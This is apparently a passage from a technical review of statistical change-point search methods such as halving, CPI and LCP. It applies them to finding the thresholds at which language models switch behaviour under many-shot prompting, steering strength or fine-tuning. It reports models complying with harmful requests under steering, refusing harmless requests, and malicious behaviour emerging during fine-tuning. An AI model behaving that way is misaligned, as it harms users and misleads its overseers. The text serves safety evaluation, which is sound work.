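Plain halving cannot recover from a wrong choice. If the second phase keeps 0 to 32 by mistake, the model refuses throughout the remaining interval, and every later choice depends on noise alone. Backtracking allows the search to recover. In each phase, it samples the three points used in plain halving and the two ends of the whole axis. These ends always lie on opposite sides of the jump, so their results show how large a real difference is.

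Before choosing a half, the method checks whether the jump is still inside the current interval. It ignores the midpoint and compares three ways of splitting the other four points:

- **Jump inside the interval:** the two points on the left against the two on the right.
- **Jump to the right of it:** the right end of the axis against the other three points.
- **Jump to the left of it:** the left end of the axis against the other three points.

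For each split, the search calculates the difference between the two groups' average rates. If the difference for "inside" is less than three-quarters of the larger of the other two differences, the search returns to the interval it last zoomed in from.

With noiseless rates in the example, the mistaken interval from 0 to 32 gives a difference of 0.415 for "inside", only half the 0.83 for "to the right", so the search goes back. The correct interval from 0 to 64 gives 0.83 for "inside" and about 0.55 for each of the others, so the search continues. A least-squares fit would suggest a cut-off of about 0.87, but Lazzaro and Pike-Burke chose 0.75 because it is simpler and gives a slightly better bound.

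The method runs for 6 log(1/(2η)) phases, rounded up, which is 30 phases for 128 gaps. It succeeds if fewer than a quarter of its decisions are wrong. With 7 wrong decisions and 23 right ones, it is still 16 steps ahead, more than the 7 it needs. After T samples, the probability that the estimate misses the jump by η or more is at most

exp(−Δ²T/(600σ²) + 13 log(1/(2η))).

Plain halving has to make the right choice in all of its J = log₂(1/(2η)) phases, with only a share of the budget for each. When J is a whole number, its error probability is at most

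2J exp(−Δ²T/(36σ²J)).

On a grid, 1/(2η) is the number of gaps. With backtracking, a finer grid adds the same number of samples whatever the error probability, whereas with plain halving it increases the number of samples needed for each further reduction in the error probability.

### Small and large budgets

Lazzaro and Pike-Burke prove that each method is close to optimal in a different range of budgets. The dividing line is

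T₁ = (σ²/Δ²)(1.59 log(1/(2η)) − 2 log 2).

Below T₁, plain halving is optimal up to constants and a small logarithmic term. Above T₁, halving with backtracking is optimal up to constants. Because Δ is usually unknown, the paper also proposes an adaptive method that spends part of the budget at the two ends of the axis to estimate Δ, then chooses between plain halving and backtracking. This method is near-optimal in both ranges.

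An evaluator who needs a reliable answer is in the large-budget range, above T₁, where the theory favours backtracking. Below T₁, the lower bound on the error probability is at least about 20%, so no method can guarantee 5%. Comparing the budget with T₁ is therefore not a good way to choose between the methods. With 128 gaps and σ = 1/2, T₁ is about 630 answers for a jump of 5 percentage points, but only about two for the jump from 2% to 85%.

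Plain halving has better constants. For the jump from 2% to 85%, its bound guarantees an error probability of at most 5% with about 520 answers. The bound for backtracking requires about 14,400, which is more than the 12,900 in the full sweep. Backtracking can have the better guarantee only on grids with more than about 100,000 gaps. Calling it "optimal up to constants" is generous, since the coefficients of T in its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 300. Real error rates may be much lower than either guarantee, so simulations are a better basis for choosing between the methods.

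Both methods return a location for the jump when the budget runs out, even if the curve is flat. An evaluator who isn't sure there is a jump should keep some of the budget for a test like the one in LCP's verification step.

### One switch or a narrow band

If a model refuses at one end of the axis and complies at the other, with a single switch between them, the evaluator can detect the jump by comparing the two ends and skip the scan. The number of halving phases grows only with the logarithm of the grid size, so a grid with 1,024 gaps takes ten phases instead of seven.

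Plain halving also samples only nine of the grid's 129 arms, the two ends and seven midpoints. This is a great advantage when each arm requires training a separate model. To find the share of harmful data at which a behaviour switches on, an evaluator could fine-tune nine models instead of the 129 that forced exploration in CPI would require. Halving takes longer, though, because each new fine-tune depends on the result of the one before, whereas a sweep can train all its models at once.

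These savings disappear if the behaviour is the same at both ends of the range. For example, a steering vector might make a model comply with harmful requests at moderate strength but produce incoherent output at high strength. Halving would compare the two ends and the midpoint, find no real difference, and choose a half at random, so it would find the band of harmful compliance only by luck.

The evaluator has to test every second arm of the 129-arm grid, 64 in all, to be sure of not skipping a band of two arms. Suppose the model never complies outside the band and complies at least 20% of the time inside it. Fourteen answers at an arm in the band then have about a 96% chance of including at least one compliance, so the scan takes 896 answers. If the rate in the band is only 2%, each arm needs 149 answers for about the same chance, and the scan takes about 9,500, close to the total for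 the full sweep. For a band of four arms, testing every fourth arm halves these totals.

One known example of the behaviour would make most of this searching unnecessary. If a user reports that the model complied when the prompt contained 61 examples, the evaluator can search by halving between 0 and 61 for one edge of the band and between 61 and 128 for the other. Halving works here because the model again behaves differently at the two ends of each range. Reports from users or red-teamers can therefore save hundreds of samples, if the evaluator first confirms them with repeated tests.

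### Searching for jumps that do not exist

An evaluator who suspects a band might ask MCPI to find two jumps. If there are fewer than two, MCPI can search forever. Graf and Thuot show that the same is true of every correct fixed-confidence algorithm, including LCP.

The reason is easiest to see when an algorithm is asked to find one jump on a flat curve. Suppose two other curves each have a tiny jump, one near the left end and the other near the right. If the jumps are small enough, any given number of samples will look practically the same on all three curves. On each curve with a jump, a correct algorithm names a wrong place with probability at most δ. Any place it names is wrong for at least one of those two curves, so it can stop on the flat curve with probability at most 2δ.

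A cap on the number of samples ends the search but doesn't prove that the curve is flat. Graf and Thuot suggest searching instead for every jump whose energy sΔ² is above a chosen minimum. They expect that a modified LCP could do this, with detection taking a number of samples on the order of σ² log(1/δ) divided by the minimum energy, but they leave the details to future work.

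## Simulations and a worked comparison of costs

At ordinary error probabilities, the theorems are compatible with anything from a handful of samples to billions, so simulations give a first estimate of how many the algorithms take. The experimenter chooses a piecewise constant curve, has a computer generate noisy samples from it, and runs each algorithm many times. None of the simulations in the three change-point papers involves a language model.

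### Track-and-Stop on short grids

Lazzaro and Pike-Burke tested MCPI, their Track-and-Stop algorithm for several jumps, on four curves with 9 to 19 arms and Gaussian noise with σ = 1. The simplest curve has six arms at a level of 2 and three at a level of 1, so its jump equals σ. This is a large jump. For scores of 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, and a jump of that size is 50 percentage points.

On three of the curves they compared MCPI with Bandit Online Clustering (BOC), an algorithm that sorts arms into groups with equal averages. They gave BOC the number of groups and the best way to divide its samples, which nobody would know in practice. BOC's sample count still rose much faster than MCPI's as δ shrank, because BOC ignores the order of the arms and has to assign each one to a group separately. The result confirms that knowing the curve is piecewise constant helps. It doesn't show whether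 adaptive sampling helps, because an even sweep can use the same knowledge, and the paper doesn't test an even sweep or halving.

As δ shrank, MCPI's average sample count rose roughly parallel to the lower bound on all four curves, including one with five jumps on 14 arms, where MCPI had to find only one of the jumps. The count can still be well above the bound. On the nine-arm curve, MCPI's published rules imply about 800 samples at the largest δ in the simulations, where the lower bound is about 150, and about 1,600 at the smallest δ, where the bound is 790.

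Lazzaro and Pike-Burke varied log(1/δ) from 20 to 100, so δ ranged from about two in a billion down to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. At δ = 5%, the same rules imply about 600 samples on the nine-arm curve, compared with a lower bound of 13. The simulations support the asymptotic theory where it ought to hold, but an evaluator working at 5% is far outside that range. Neither 100 runs per setting nor 1,000 would be enough to check an error rate of two in a billion.

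Other work on Track-and-Stop uses similar values of δ. *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (2025) compared two variants at δ = 10⁻⁸⁰. One came close to the lower bound, while the other kept oscillating between answers and needed far more samples. Such differences are easy to see when δ is very small, because the fixed number of samples used for exploration is then a negligible share of the total.

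### Long grids and ordinary error probabilities

Graf and Thuot tested larger grids and compared MCPI with their own algorithm, LCP. Every jump had size 1, the noise was Gaussian with σ = 1, and some simulations used δ = 5%. They ran each setting 1,000 times, except the curve with ten jumps, which they ran 100 times. To apply MCPI to a continuous axis, they spaced its arms at the required precision.

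The first simulation used a grid of 2,049 arms, with δ = 5% and two opposite jumps that formed a raised band of width s. As the band widened, LCP's average sample count fell roughly in proportion to 1/s, as the theory of detection predicts. MCPI's count did not depend on s. LCP needed fewer samples than MCPI when the band was moderately wide.

Graf and Thuot then fixed the width at a quarter of the axis and varied the precision from 33 to 2,049 arms. LCP's count rose only slightly, while MCPI's rose nearly in proportion to the number of arms once the grid was fine.

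They also varied δ on a grid of 257 arms, with log(1/δ) from 20 to 120. As δ shrank, LCP's sample count rose faster than MCPI's, which hardly changed, but MCPI had the lower average only when δ was below about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With a single jump on 129 arms, the grid size of the many-shot example, LCP again needed fewer samples at moderate values of δ.

Forced exploration explains these results, since it makes MCPI sample evenly until each of the K arms has about K samples. If every arm has n samples, the evidence for a jump of size Δ is on average

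Z = nΔ²/(4σ²),

which reaches the stopping threshold β when n = 4σ²β/Δ². If this number is smaller than K, MCPI certifies the jump before it has begun to focus on it. It then behaves as an even sweep with a stopping rule, and its cost is K × 4σ²β/Δ². If the number is larger than K, MCPI stops some time after K² samples.

For the grid of 2,049 arms, the calculation gives about 580,000 samples regardless of the band's width. For the grid of 257 arms, it gives about 67,000 samples at log(1/δ) = 20 and 70,000 at 120, which is why MCPI's sample count hardly changed. On the curve with ten jumps, Graf and Thuot found that MCPI needed four times as many samples on a grid with four times as many arms, as expected if it never left the even phase.

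Part of LCP's advantage in this comparison may come from tuning. Graf and Thuot set the parameter that controls how cautiously LCP detects intervals to 1, although their theorem allows at most 1/4. LCP's verification step still guards against false reports, but the theorem's bound on the number of samples no longer applies. MCPI has no such parameter to relax, and its threshold comes from a conservative proof.

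Track-and-Stop did well in the benchmark studies that Poiani and colleagues cite, so these results also don't show that it performs poorly in general. It does poorly here because its forced exploration covers hundreds of arms when only two or four of them matter.

### Halving under a fixed budget

Lazzaro and Pike-Burke's fixed-budget paper tested halving with and without backtracking. Its main comparison used a jump of σ/4 and a precision of 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a grid with 50 million gaps. Over 1,000 runs at each budget, plain halving failed less often at small budgets, but backtracking reached a failure rate near zero at a smaller budget. The adaptive method, which used 5% of its budget to estimate the jump, did well across the whole range of budgets.

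The advantage of backtracking shrank as the required precision became coarser, down to the equivalent of 50 gaps. Evaluators' grids usually have tens or hundreds of gaps. Plain halving needs only six or seven correct decisions in a row on such a grid, so being able to undo a mistake is worth less than the extra samples it takes.

The same paper compared plain halving with earlier methods for active change-point search. Hall and Molchanov's 2003 method, SRR, takes half its samples in an even sweep, then samples within a shrinking confidence interval, returning to the previous interval if the jump seems to have disappeared. Hayashi and colleagues' 2019 method, ACPD, scores each region by how likely it is to contain a change and uses Bayesian optimisation to decide where to sample next. Each method was given at most 60 samples, partly because ACPD is slow to compute. The jump was twice σ, and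 an estimate counted as correct if it fell within a tenth of the axis's length from the true change point.

With the jump at 0.7, ACPD's failure rate fell fastest, and plain halving and SRR were about level with each other. With the jump at 0.01, ACPD and SRR did much worse, while plain halving did about as well as before. Lazzaro and Pike-Burke tried 50 combinations of settings for SRR, and none made a significant difference.

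This is because a jump at 0.01 leaves only 1% of the axis on one side. ACPD began with ten random points, which all miss that 1% about 90% of the time. Halving starts by sampling both ends, so it always has data from both sides of the jump. A model that begins to comply after one or two examples out of 128 would cause the same problem. An evaluator who uses a general-purpose adaptive method should at least make it test both ends first.

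### What the simulated curves leave out

Every simulated curve consisted of flat stretches with at least one jump, the noise was independent from sample to sample, and the algorithms that needed the noise variance were given the correct value. The simulations therefore measure efficiency when the assumptions hold. They can't show whether a model's response curve has flat stretches, how often an algorithm would report a jump on a curve that rises gradually, or what happens when the same few prompts produce correlated scores. Running them a million times instead of a thousand wouldn't answer these questions, because every sample would still come from the same idealised statistical model.

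The fixed-confidence papers also report only how many samples the algorithms took, not how often their answers were wrong. For LCP at δ = 5%, 1,000 runs would have been enough to show whether the true error rate is near 5% or far below it. A rate far below 5% would mean the stopping rule takes more samples than it needs.

### An example with 100 arms

No simulation in these papers compares CPI with an even sweep and halving on the same curve, but the formulas are simple enough to compare by hand. Suppose an evaluator has a grid of K = 100 arms, and the compliance rate jumps from 5% to 65% near the middle, so Δ = 0.6. The evaluator accepts an error probability of δ = 0.05 and uses σ² = 1/4, the largest possible noise variance for scores of 0 and 1.

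The lower bound for any correct algorithm is

(8σ²/Δ²) log(1/(4δ)) = (2/0.36) × log 5 ≈ 9 samples.

CPI's forced exploration keeps the sampling even until t = K² = 10,000. At that point each arm has 100 samples and the evidence for the jump is about

Z = 100 × 0.36/(4 × 0.25) = 36.

The threshold is considerably higher. Its main term is

log(γt(K − 1)/δ) = log(19.4 million × 10,000 × 99/0.05) ≈ 33.6,

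and adding 8 log 33.6 ≈ 28.1 gives β ≈ 62. Each sample on both sides of the jump adds 0.36 to the evidence, so CPI needs about 172 samples on each side. It already has 100. It takes the other 144 or so while topping up the remaining arms, and stops after about 10,300 samples in all. Only about 340 of these come from the two arms beside the jump.

An even sweep with the same stopping rule needs about 174 samples at every arm, because the threshold rises slightly with t. The total is 17,400 samples, so CPI reduces the number by a factor of only 1.7. This factor would approach K/2 = 50 as δ goes to zero, but so slowly that it would be about four at δ = e⁻¹⁰⁰.

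Halving needs far fewer samples if the evaluator knows that the rate is 5% before the jump and 65% after it. At each stage, the evaluator samples the midpoint of the remaining interval n times and checks whether the average is above or below 35%, halfway between the two levels. Seven stages are enough because the grid has 99 gaps and 2⁷ = 128.

The number of samples per stage follows from Hoeffding's inequality. It states that the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 exceeds its true value by r or more with probability at most exp(−2nr²), and likewise for falling short. A wrong decision requires an error of 0.3, so its probability is at most exp(−0.18n). For all seven decisions to be right with probability at least 95%, it is enough that

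7 exp(−0.18n) ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log(140)/0.18 ≈ 27.5.

The search involves only seven arms and takes 28 samples at each of seven stages. That makes 196 samples, about a fiftieth of what CPI takes.

### Making the comparison fairer

Much of that fiftyfold difference comes from giving halving information that CPI doesn't have, namely both levels and the fact that there is exactly one jump. An even sweep with the same information would also need fewer samples. The evaluator could take n samples at every arm and choose the gap that best fits a jump from 5% to 65%. This misplaces the jump by k arms only if the average of nk samples is off by at least 0.3, which has probability at most exp(−0.18nk). Summing these bounds over every k in both directions gives less than 5% when n = 21, so the sweep takes 2,100 samples. Adaptive sampling then reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 11.

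The search can also fail if the assumed levels are wrong. If the rate after the jump were 30% instead of 65%, samples at a midpoint beyond the jump would average less than 35% about two times in three, and the search would move away from the jump. Plain halving avoids this by comparing the midpoint with the two ends of the interval, although the evaluator still needs a minimum jump size to choose a budget. The bound in Lazzaro and Pike-Burke's fixed-budget paper guarantees an error probability of at most 5% with about 930 samples.

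The table lists these figures. The counts for CPI and the even sweep with CPI's threshold are typical stopping points, while those for halving and the even sweep with known levels are budgets that guarantee the 5% error probability.

| Method | What the evaluator must know | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | | 9 |
| Halving, levels known | Both levels, exactly one jump | 196 |
| Plain halving | Minimum jump size, exactly one jump | 930 |
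| Even sweep, levels known | Both levels, exactly one jump | 2,100 |
| CPI | Noise variance | 10,300 |
| Even sweep, CPI's threshold | Noise variance | 17,400 |
| Halving with backtracking | Minimum jump size, exactly one jump | 26,100 |

Halving with backtracking performed well in simulations, but it comes last here because its proof uses loose constants. The 196 samples for halving with known levels are also more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any scores between 0 and 1. Exact binomial probabilities show that 12 samples per stage are enough if the evaluator takes four or more compliances to mean that the midpoint is past the jump, which brings the whole search to 84 samples.

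CPI's threshold is also loose, but lowering it would not make CPI better than an even sweep. Suppose CPI were proved correct with the lower threshold that Garivier and Kaufmann established for best-arm identification, log(2t(K − 1)/δ). The evidence would pass that threshold with 47 samples at every arm, or 4,700 in total. CPI would still be in its even phase, so it would take the same number of samples as the sweep. The 1.7-fold saving in the table exists only because the proved threshold is high enough to keep CPI sampling past 10,000 samples.

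CPI would have to explore less to save more samples. An evaluator might take ten samples at each arm, then sample only next to the largest observed difference, keeping the proved threshold. If that difference is at the true jump, this takes about 1,300 samples, including 1,000 for exploration. The protection against false reports remains because it doesn't depend on how the evaluator chooses the arms.

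The risk is that the search takes much longer or never stops. With ten samples per arm, chance differences among the arms at 65% will sometimes exceed the real jump. More samples from those arms usually shrink a false difference, but the search might not return to the true jump if the first ten samples from each arm beside it happened to show little difference. Garivier and Kaufmann found that tracking without forced exploration sometimes fails in simulations. A less extreme rule might start with ten samples per arm and add more only occasionally, but none of the three change-point papers tests one.

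Another option is to find the jump by halving and then confirm it with Graf and Thuot's verification test, which needs about 164 fresh samples for a jump of 60 points at δ = 5%. Halving takes 196 samples, so the total is about 360. Each step has up to a 5% chance of failing, so if the jump exists, the evaluator correctly locates and confirms it at least 90% of the time. If the curve is flat, the test wrongly confirms a jump at most 5% of the time.

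## Experiments that vary one setting of a model

Whether the simulation results carry over to real models depends on the shape of real response curves. Experimenters have traced such curves by varying one setting and scoring the model's outputs at each value. None used a change-point algorithm, and most chose all the values in advance, so their results are evidence about the shape of the curves, not about how to search them.

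If a rate is 5% at one grid point and 95% at the next, the experiment can't show whether the curve jumps or rises steeply between them. Intermediate rates are more informative because they are evidence against a single jump, which would produce only two levels.

### Comparing outputs from left and right

In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) searched for abrupt changes as they varied an integer in the prompt, the temperature, and the stage of training, each in even steps. In the prompt tests, they generated 10,280 ten-token outputs for each integer. Their largest model had about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

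The method needs no score such as "complied" or "refused". For every gap between neighbouring values, it pools the outputs from the L nearest values on the left and does the same on the right. It then measures how reliably an ideal classifier could tell which side an output came from. Let P(x) be the probability of output x in the left-hand pool and Q(x) its probability in the right-hand pool. The measure that Arnold and colleagues used most is equivalent to

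D = ½ Σₓ (P(x) − Q(x))²/(P(x) + Q(x)).

D is 0 if the two pools have the same distribution and 1 if they have no output in common. If a model's only possible outputs were compliance and refusal, and it complied with 2% of requests on the left and 85% on the right, D would be about 0.70.

With L = 3, a single jump between flat stretches raises D only at the gap with the jump and the two gaps on each side of it. A long climb produces a wider peak, but a climb over two or three values is hard to tell from a jump because pooling blurs both.

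One prompt stated that an integer was larger than 42 and asked whether this was true. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, D peaked clearly around 42 and was fairly flat elsewhere. A chat-tuned Llama model showed the same peak. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, showed no peak, so their answers did not depend noticeably on whether the number was larger than 42.

Arnold and colleagues also tried prompts containing only an integer. The outputs of all the Pythia models changed sharply when the integer went from 2020 to 2021. The likely cause is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and 2021 as two. Comparing whole distributions can reveal changes like this, which an evaluator scoring a chosen behaviour would probably not have looked for. However, the method used thousands of outputs per value and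 works best with access to the model's output probabilities.

Both prompt tests use an axis with a built-in boundary, since the correct answer changes just after 42 in one and the encoding changes at 2021 in the other. Adding a prompt example or slightly strengthening a steering vector crosses no such boundary, so these results give little reason to expect jumps on other axes.

Temperature also produced peaks. Using the smallest Pythia model and 20,480 outputs per value, Arnold and colleagues found peaks at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Below 0.02 the model nearly always wrote the same text, and above 0.5 its text became close to random. Neither peak can be a true jump. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, the probability of that token at temperature T is

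pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

which varies smoothly for every T above zero. Suppose the scores of the two leading tokens differ by 0.05 and all the others are far behind. The second token then has a probability of 0.7% at T = 0.01, 8% at 0.02 and 27% at 0.05. On a coarse grid from 0 to 2, this climb would look like a jump.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that the change at 0.5 is better described as a crossover than as a phase transition. They found a similar change in a basic model that draws each word according to its overall frequency, regardless of the other words. The positions of the peaks also depended strongly on the prompt, so a threshold temperature measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

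### The number of prompt examples

Bigelow and colleagues measured how quickly models adopt a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, as the number of examples of it in the prompt increases. They recorded the probability that the model's next answer would match the persona. They tested 25 numbers of examples, using every number up to 8 and then increasingly wide steps up to 128. They combined each with 29 steering strengths and averaged over 100 random sequences of examples per combination, for a total of 72,500 readings for each model and persona.

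In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues fitted these curves with

log(p/(1 − p)) = am + b + γN^(1−α),

where p is the probability of an answer that matches the persona, N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and a, b, γ and α are fitted numbers. The left-hand side is called the log odds. A curve of this kind, which is S-shaped between 0 and 1, is a sigmoid.

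They derived the formula by treating the model as if it were comparing two hypotheses, that the persona applies and that it doesn't. The number b is the log odds that the persona applies before any examples, so it is well below zero for a persona that the model normally avoids. Each example adds evidence for the persona, but less than the one before, because the exponent 1 − α is below 1. Steering adds the same amount of evidence regardless of the number of examples. A vector that favours the persona therefore shifts the curve to the left, so fewer examples are needed.

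The probability passes 50% when the log odds reach zero. Solving for N gives the crossover,

N\* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

The predicted crossovers correlated with the measured ones at 0.97 in both Llama-3.1-8B and a Gemma model, and at 0.91 in a Qwen model.

This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence that a crossover can be located with few measurements. To test the predictions, Bigelow and colleagues left out up to three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and fitted the formula to all the others, so each prediction relied on measurements at 650 or more combinations of examples and steering. A correlation also does not measure the typical error, since predictions that were all double the true values would correlate perfectly with them.

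In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the probability rises gradually with the number of examples, although they call the change sudden. For example, with b = −4, γ = 1, an exponent of 1/2 and no steering, the probability starts at 1.8% and reaches 10% at about 3 examples, 50% at 16 and 90% at 38. Each additional example raises it by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Other values of γ would stretch or compress this curve without changing its proportions. Without steering, the number of examples needed for 90% divided by the number needed for 10% is

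((|b| + 2.2)/(|b| − 2.2))^(1/(1−α)),

where 2.2 is the log odds of a 90% probability. For a curve that starts at 2%, this ratio is at least 3.6. If such a curve reaches 10% at 20 examples, it cannot reach 90% before about 72. The jump from 2% to 85% between 40 and 41 examples, which served as an example in earlier sections, is therefore impossible under this formula. Only a curve that starts extremely low can be nearly a step. Even with starting odds of two in a billion and an exponent of 1/2, the ratio is still about 1.55.

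The formula describes averages over many sequences of examples, and a single sequence may produce a sharper change. The questions were about the model's character and had one-word answers, so requests to write something harmful may not follow the same curve.

The range of example counts over which behaviour changes also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after a few examples, much sooner than the smaller models, so most of a grid from 0 to 128 examples would lie on the upper plateau. An evaluator of a large model should therefore place more test points near zero.

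### Refusal at different steering strengths

Steering can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Genesis Steering* (2026) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts from OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 steering vectors derived from different kinds of refusal, such as declining to give professional advice or to answer incomplete questions, and tested each on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

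The table gives the refusal rates for two vectors from each paper. The rates from Joad and colleagues are for a Gemma model given benign prompts. The two papers measure strength in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

| Steering vector | Refusal rate at each strength |
|---|---|
| *Genesis Steering*, steepest | 22% at 2, 59% at 4, 99% at 6, 100% at 8 |
| *Genesis Steering*, shallowest | 22% at 2, 35% at 4, 70% at 6, 92% at 8 |
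| Joad and colleagues, professional advice | 29% at 10, 82% at 30, 100% at 60, 100% at 100 |
| Joad and colleagues, incomplete questions | 20% at 10, 38% at 30, 47% at 60, 88% at 100 |

Even with the steepest vector in *Genesis Steering*, the rate does not rise in a single jump. The rates of 22%, 59% and 99% have standard errors of at most five percentage points, so they are much too far apart to be chance variation around two levels. The paper tested four strengths, which is too few to rule out two or more jumps, but a steady climb is the simpler explanation.

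Joad and colleagues found that vectors derived from safety refusals raised the refusal rate steeply and brought it to its maximum at lower strengths than vectors derived from refusals over missing information or missing abilities. At high strengths, all of the vectors made the model refuse nearly everything, so measuring only at a high strength would have missed the difference.

The start of these curves is less reliable. Joad and colleagues chose their prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the benign ones. Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of them at a strength of 10, which suggests that weak steering first reduced refusals. But the drop may instead come from how they chose or scored the prompts, because they also report that a Llama model refused 26% with no steering, when the selection should have given 50%.

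### When the midpoint moves or the curve turns back

An evaluator who finds a threshold in ordinary chat may want to know whether it holds when the model calls tools over several turns as an agent. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured refusal in both settings with about 200 test items. Each curve of refusal against steering strength needed at least five strengths, the largest at least four times the smallest, and a midpoint within that range, where the midpoint is the strength at which the fitted curve has made half of its total change.

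In Qwen2.5-7B, the midpoint for inducing refusal was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was lower in chat (4.8) than in the agent setting (5.9). An evaluator who used Qwen's chat midpoint for the agent would be 60% too high, however precisely they had measured it.

Pinto discarded incoherent outputs, so some points are based on far fewer than 200. In one comparison that Pinto kept, only eight matched pairs were left at one strength. Points at high strengths may therefore be the least reliable, even though every strength started with the same number of items.

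Pinto fitted a logistic curve, a common type of sigmoid, and also tried other shapes. The logistic curve was the preferred fit in only one of five cases. Changing the shape altered the size of the estimated shift between chat and agent by a factor of up to three, but not its direction. The data support a gradual change more strongly than they support any particular formula for it.

In one case, OLMo-2-7B's response to a refusal-inducing vector in the agent setting reached 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the output became incoherent. The fitted curve did not capture the rise, and its midpoint was at 37.1, where the response was falling. That midpoint suggested that the agent needed about 20 more units of steering than the chat model, but directly comparing where each response passed one-half suggested that it needed 3.6 fewer. Pinto excluded the case from the main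 results.

This is a real example of the narrow band that makes halving fail, because there is almost no response at strength 0 or 43. Bigelow and colleagues saw a similar failure when they steered personas much harder than in their main analysis. The probability of a matching answer moved back towards 50%, the chance level for a yes-or-no question, even when the prompt contained many examples.

An evaluator searching along steering strength therefore needs to measure coherence as well as refusal, and to search only strengths at which the output still makes sense. Otherwise, an algorithm that looks for the largest jump could report the point where the model breaks down instead of the rise the evaluator is looking for, because the fall at the far end may be steeper.

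### Basins and the thresholds of single prompts

Research on model activations gives a reason to expect sharper changes than these average curves show. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that activations lie in separate regions, called basins. The model's later layers draw nearby activations together if they are in the same basin and push them apart if they are in different ones.

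To find the basins, they took activations along a circle, passed them through several layers and measured how much the layers stretched each part of the circle. The basins were the parts that stretched little, separated by barriers that stretched a lot. In Llama 3 8B, they found two basins along the steering direction for refusal. Activations from refusals tended to lie in one and those from compliant answers in the other. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin at the start of a reply to a harmless question was enough to make the model refuse.

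The refusal experiment illustrates the idea with a few responses but no measured rates. Finlayson and colleagues tested it quantitatively by steering a model from English to Chinese. They chose a separate strength for each token so that its activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of text like that used for tuning, the most likely next token was non-Chinese 10.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% when they used the best single strength for every token. On a different kind of text, the figures were 6.6% and 8.2%. These improvements suggest that the basins matter for steering, but they don't show how sharply refusal changes.

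If the idea holds for refusal, a single prompt could switch abruptly once the steering is strong enough to carry its activation over the barrier. Different prompts would switch at different strengths. Suppose each prompt has one threshold, below which the model complies and above which it refuses. The average refusal rate at strength x is then

R(x) = (number of prompts with thresholds of x or less)/(number of prompts).

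With 100 prompts and 100 different thresholds, this curve consists of 100 jumps of one percentage point each and looks like a slope. A single large jump appears only if many prompts share nearly the same threshold. On this reading, 37% of the thresholds for the steepest vector in *Genesis Steering* were between strengths of 2 and 4, and another 40% were between 4 and 6.

A single prompt can have a threshold even without basins. If the model always chooses the most likely token, as in Pinto's experiments, repeating a prompt at the same strength normally gives the same answer. The curve for that prompt is then piecewise constant, with only zeros and ones as values, and has no sampling noise.

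An evaluator could use this by searching each prompt separately. On a grid of 129 strengths, repeated halving needs nine outputs per prompt. For 100 prompts, that is 900 outputs instead of 12,900 for a full sweep, and the thresholds together give the whole average curve. The saving depends on each prompt's answer switching only once. A prompt whose answer changes back, as in OLMo, would give a misleading threshold, so the evaluator would need to check some prompts at extra strengths.

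### The steps of a training run

A curve plotted over training steps can also contain brief disturbances. Arnold and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints saved at regular intervals, using 1,536 outputs per prompt from each. When they compared only neighbouring checkpoints, their measure D peaked at three points in training for short prompts. At each peak, a single checkpoint behaved differently and the next was almost back to normal. Pooling six checkpoints on each side largely averaged out these outliers.

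The theory behind Lazzaro and Pike-Burke's algorithms requires every flat stretch to contain at least two arms, but such an outlier forms a stretch of only one, with a jump on each side. CPI could certify either jump because the outputs really do differ, even though the evaluator was looking for a lasting change. Testing one or two checkpoints further along would reveal the mistake with little extra work.

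The position of a switch also depends on which behaviour the evaluator measures. The paper *Emergent Misalignment* tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at every checkpoint during fine-tuning on medical and mathematical data. In the medical runs, hallucination rose sharply early on, and malicious behaviour emerged about 18 to 22 checkpoints later. In the mathematical runs, hallucination rose but malicious behaviour did not follow. The paper describes misalignment as developing gradually.

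An evaluator who finds the rise in hallucination could therefore concentrate tests for malicious behaviour on the next two dozen checkpoints and ignore the earlier ones. But the mathematical runs show that the expected switch may never happen, so the search needs a limit on the number of samples.

### Whether the order of training matters

Assigning one rate to each point on the axis is reasonable for prompt examples, temperature and steering, because each query starts from the same model. It may not be reasonable for training, because a model keeps the effects of earlier data. A model trained on harmful data, then harmless data, then the same harmful data again may not behave as it did after the first round of harmful training. A system shows hysteresis if a behaviour switches on at one point as a setting increases but switches off at a different point as the setting decreases.

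Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested for this by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran a version that started and ended with safe advice. The two datasets contained answers to the same 6,000 questions.

At every 25th checkpoint, they sampled 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions, 400 in total. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If the responses were independent, the standard error of a rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points, but they are not fully independent because they answer the same eight questions.

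The first results looked like strong hysteresis. Training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, and about 40 examples of safe advice reversed most of the effect. When Rao and colleagues returned to risky advice, the model stayed aligned, so the short period of safe training seemed to have made it resistant.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, risky advice could make the model misaligned again. The apparent resistance had come largely from the difference in length, which had nothing to do with safety. Medical advice gave similar results, so the effect was not unique to finance.

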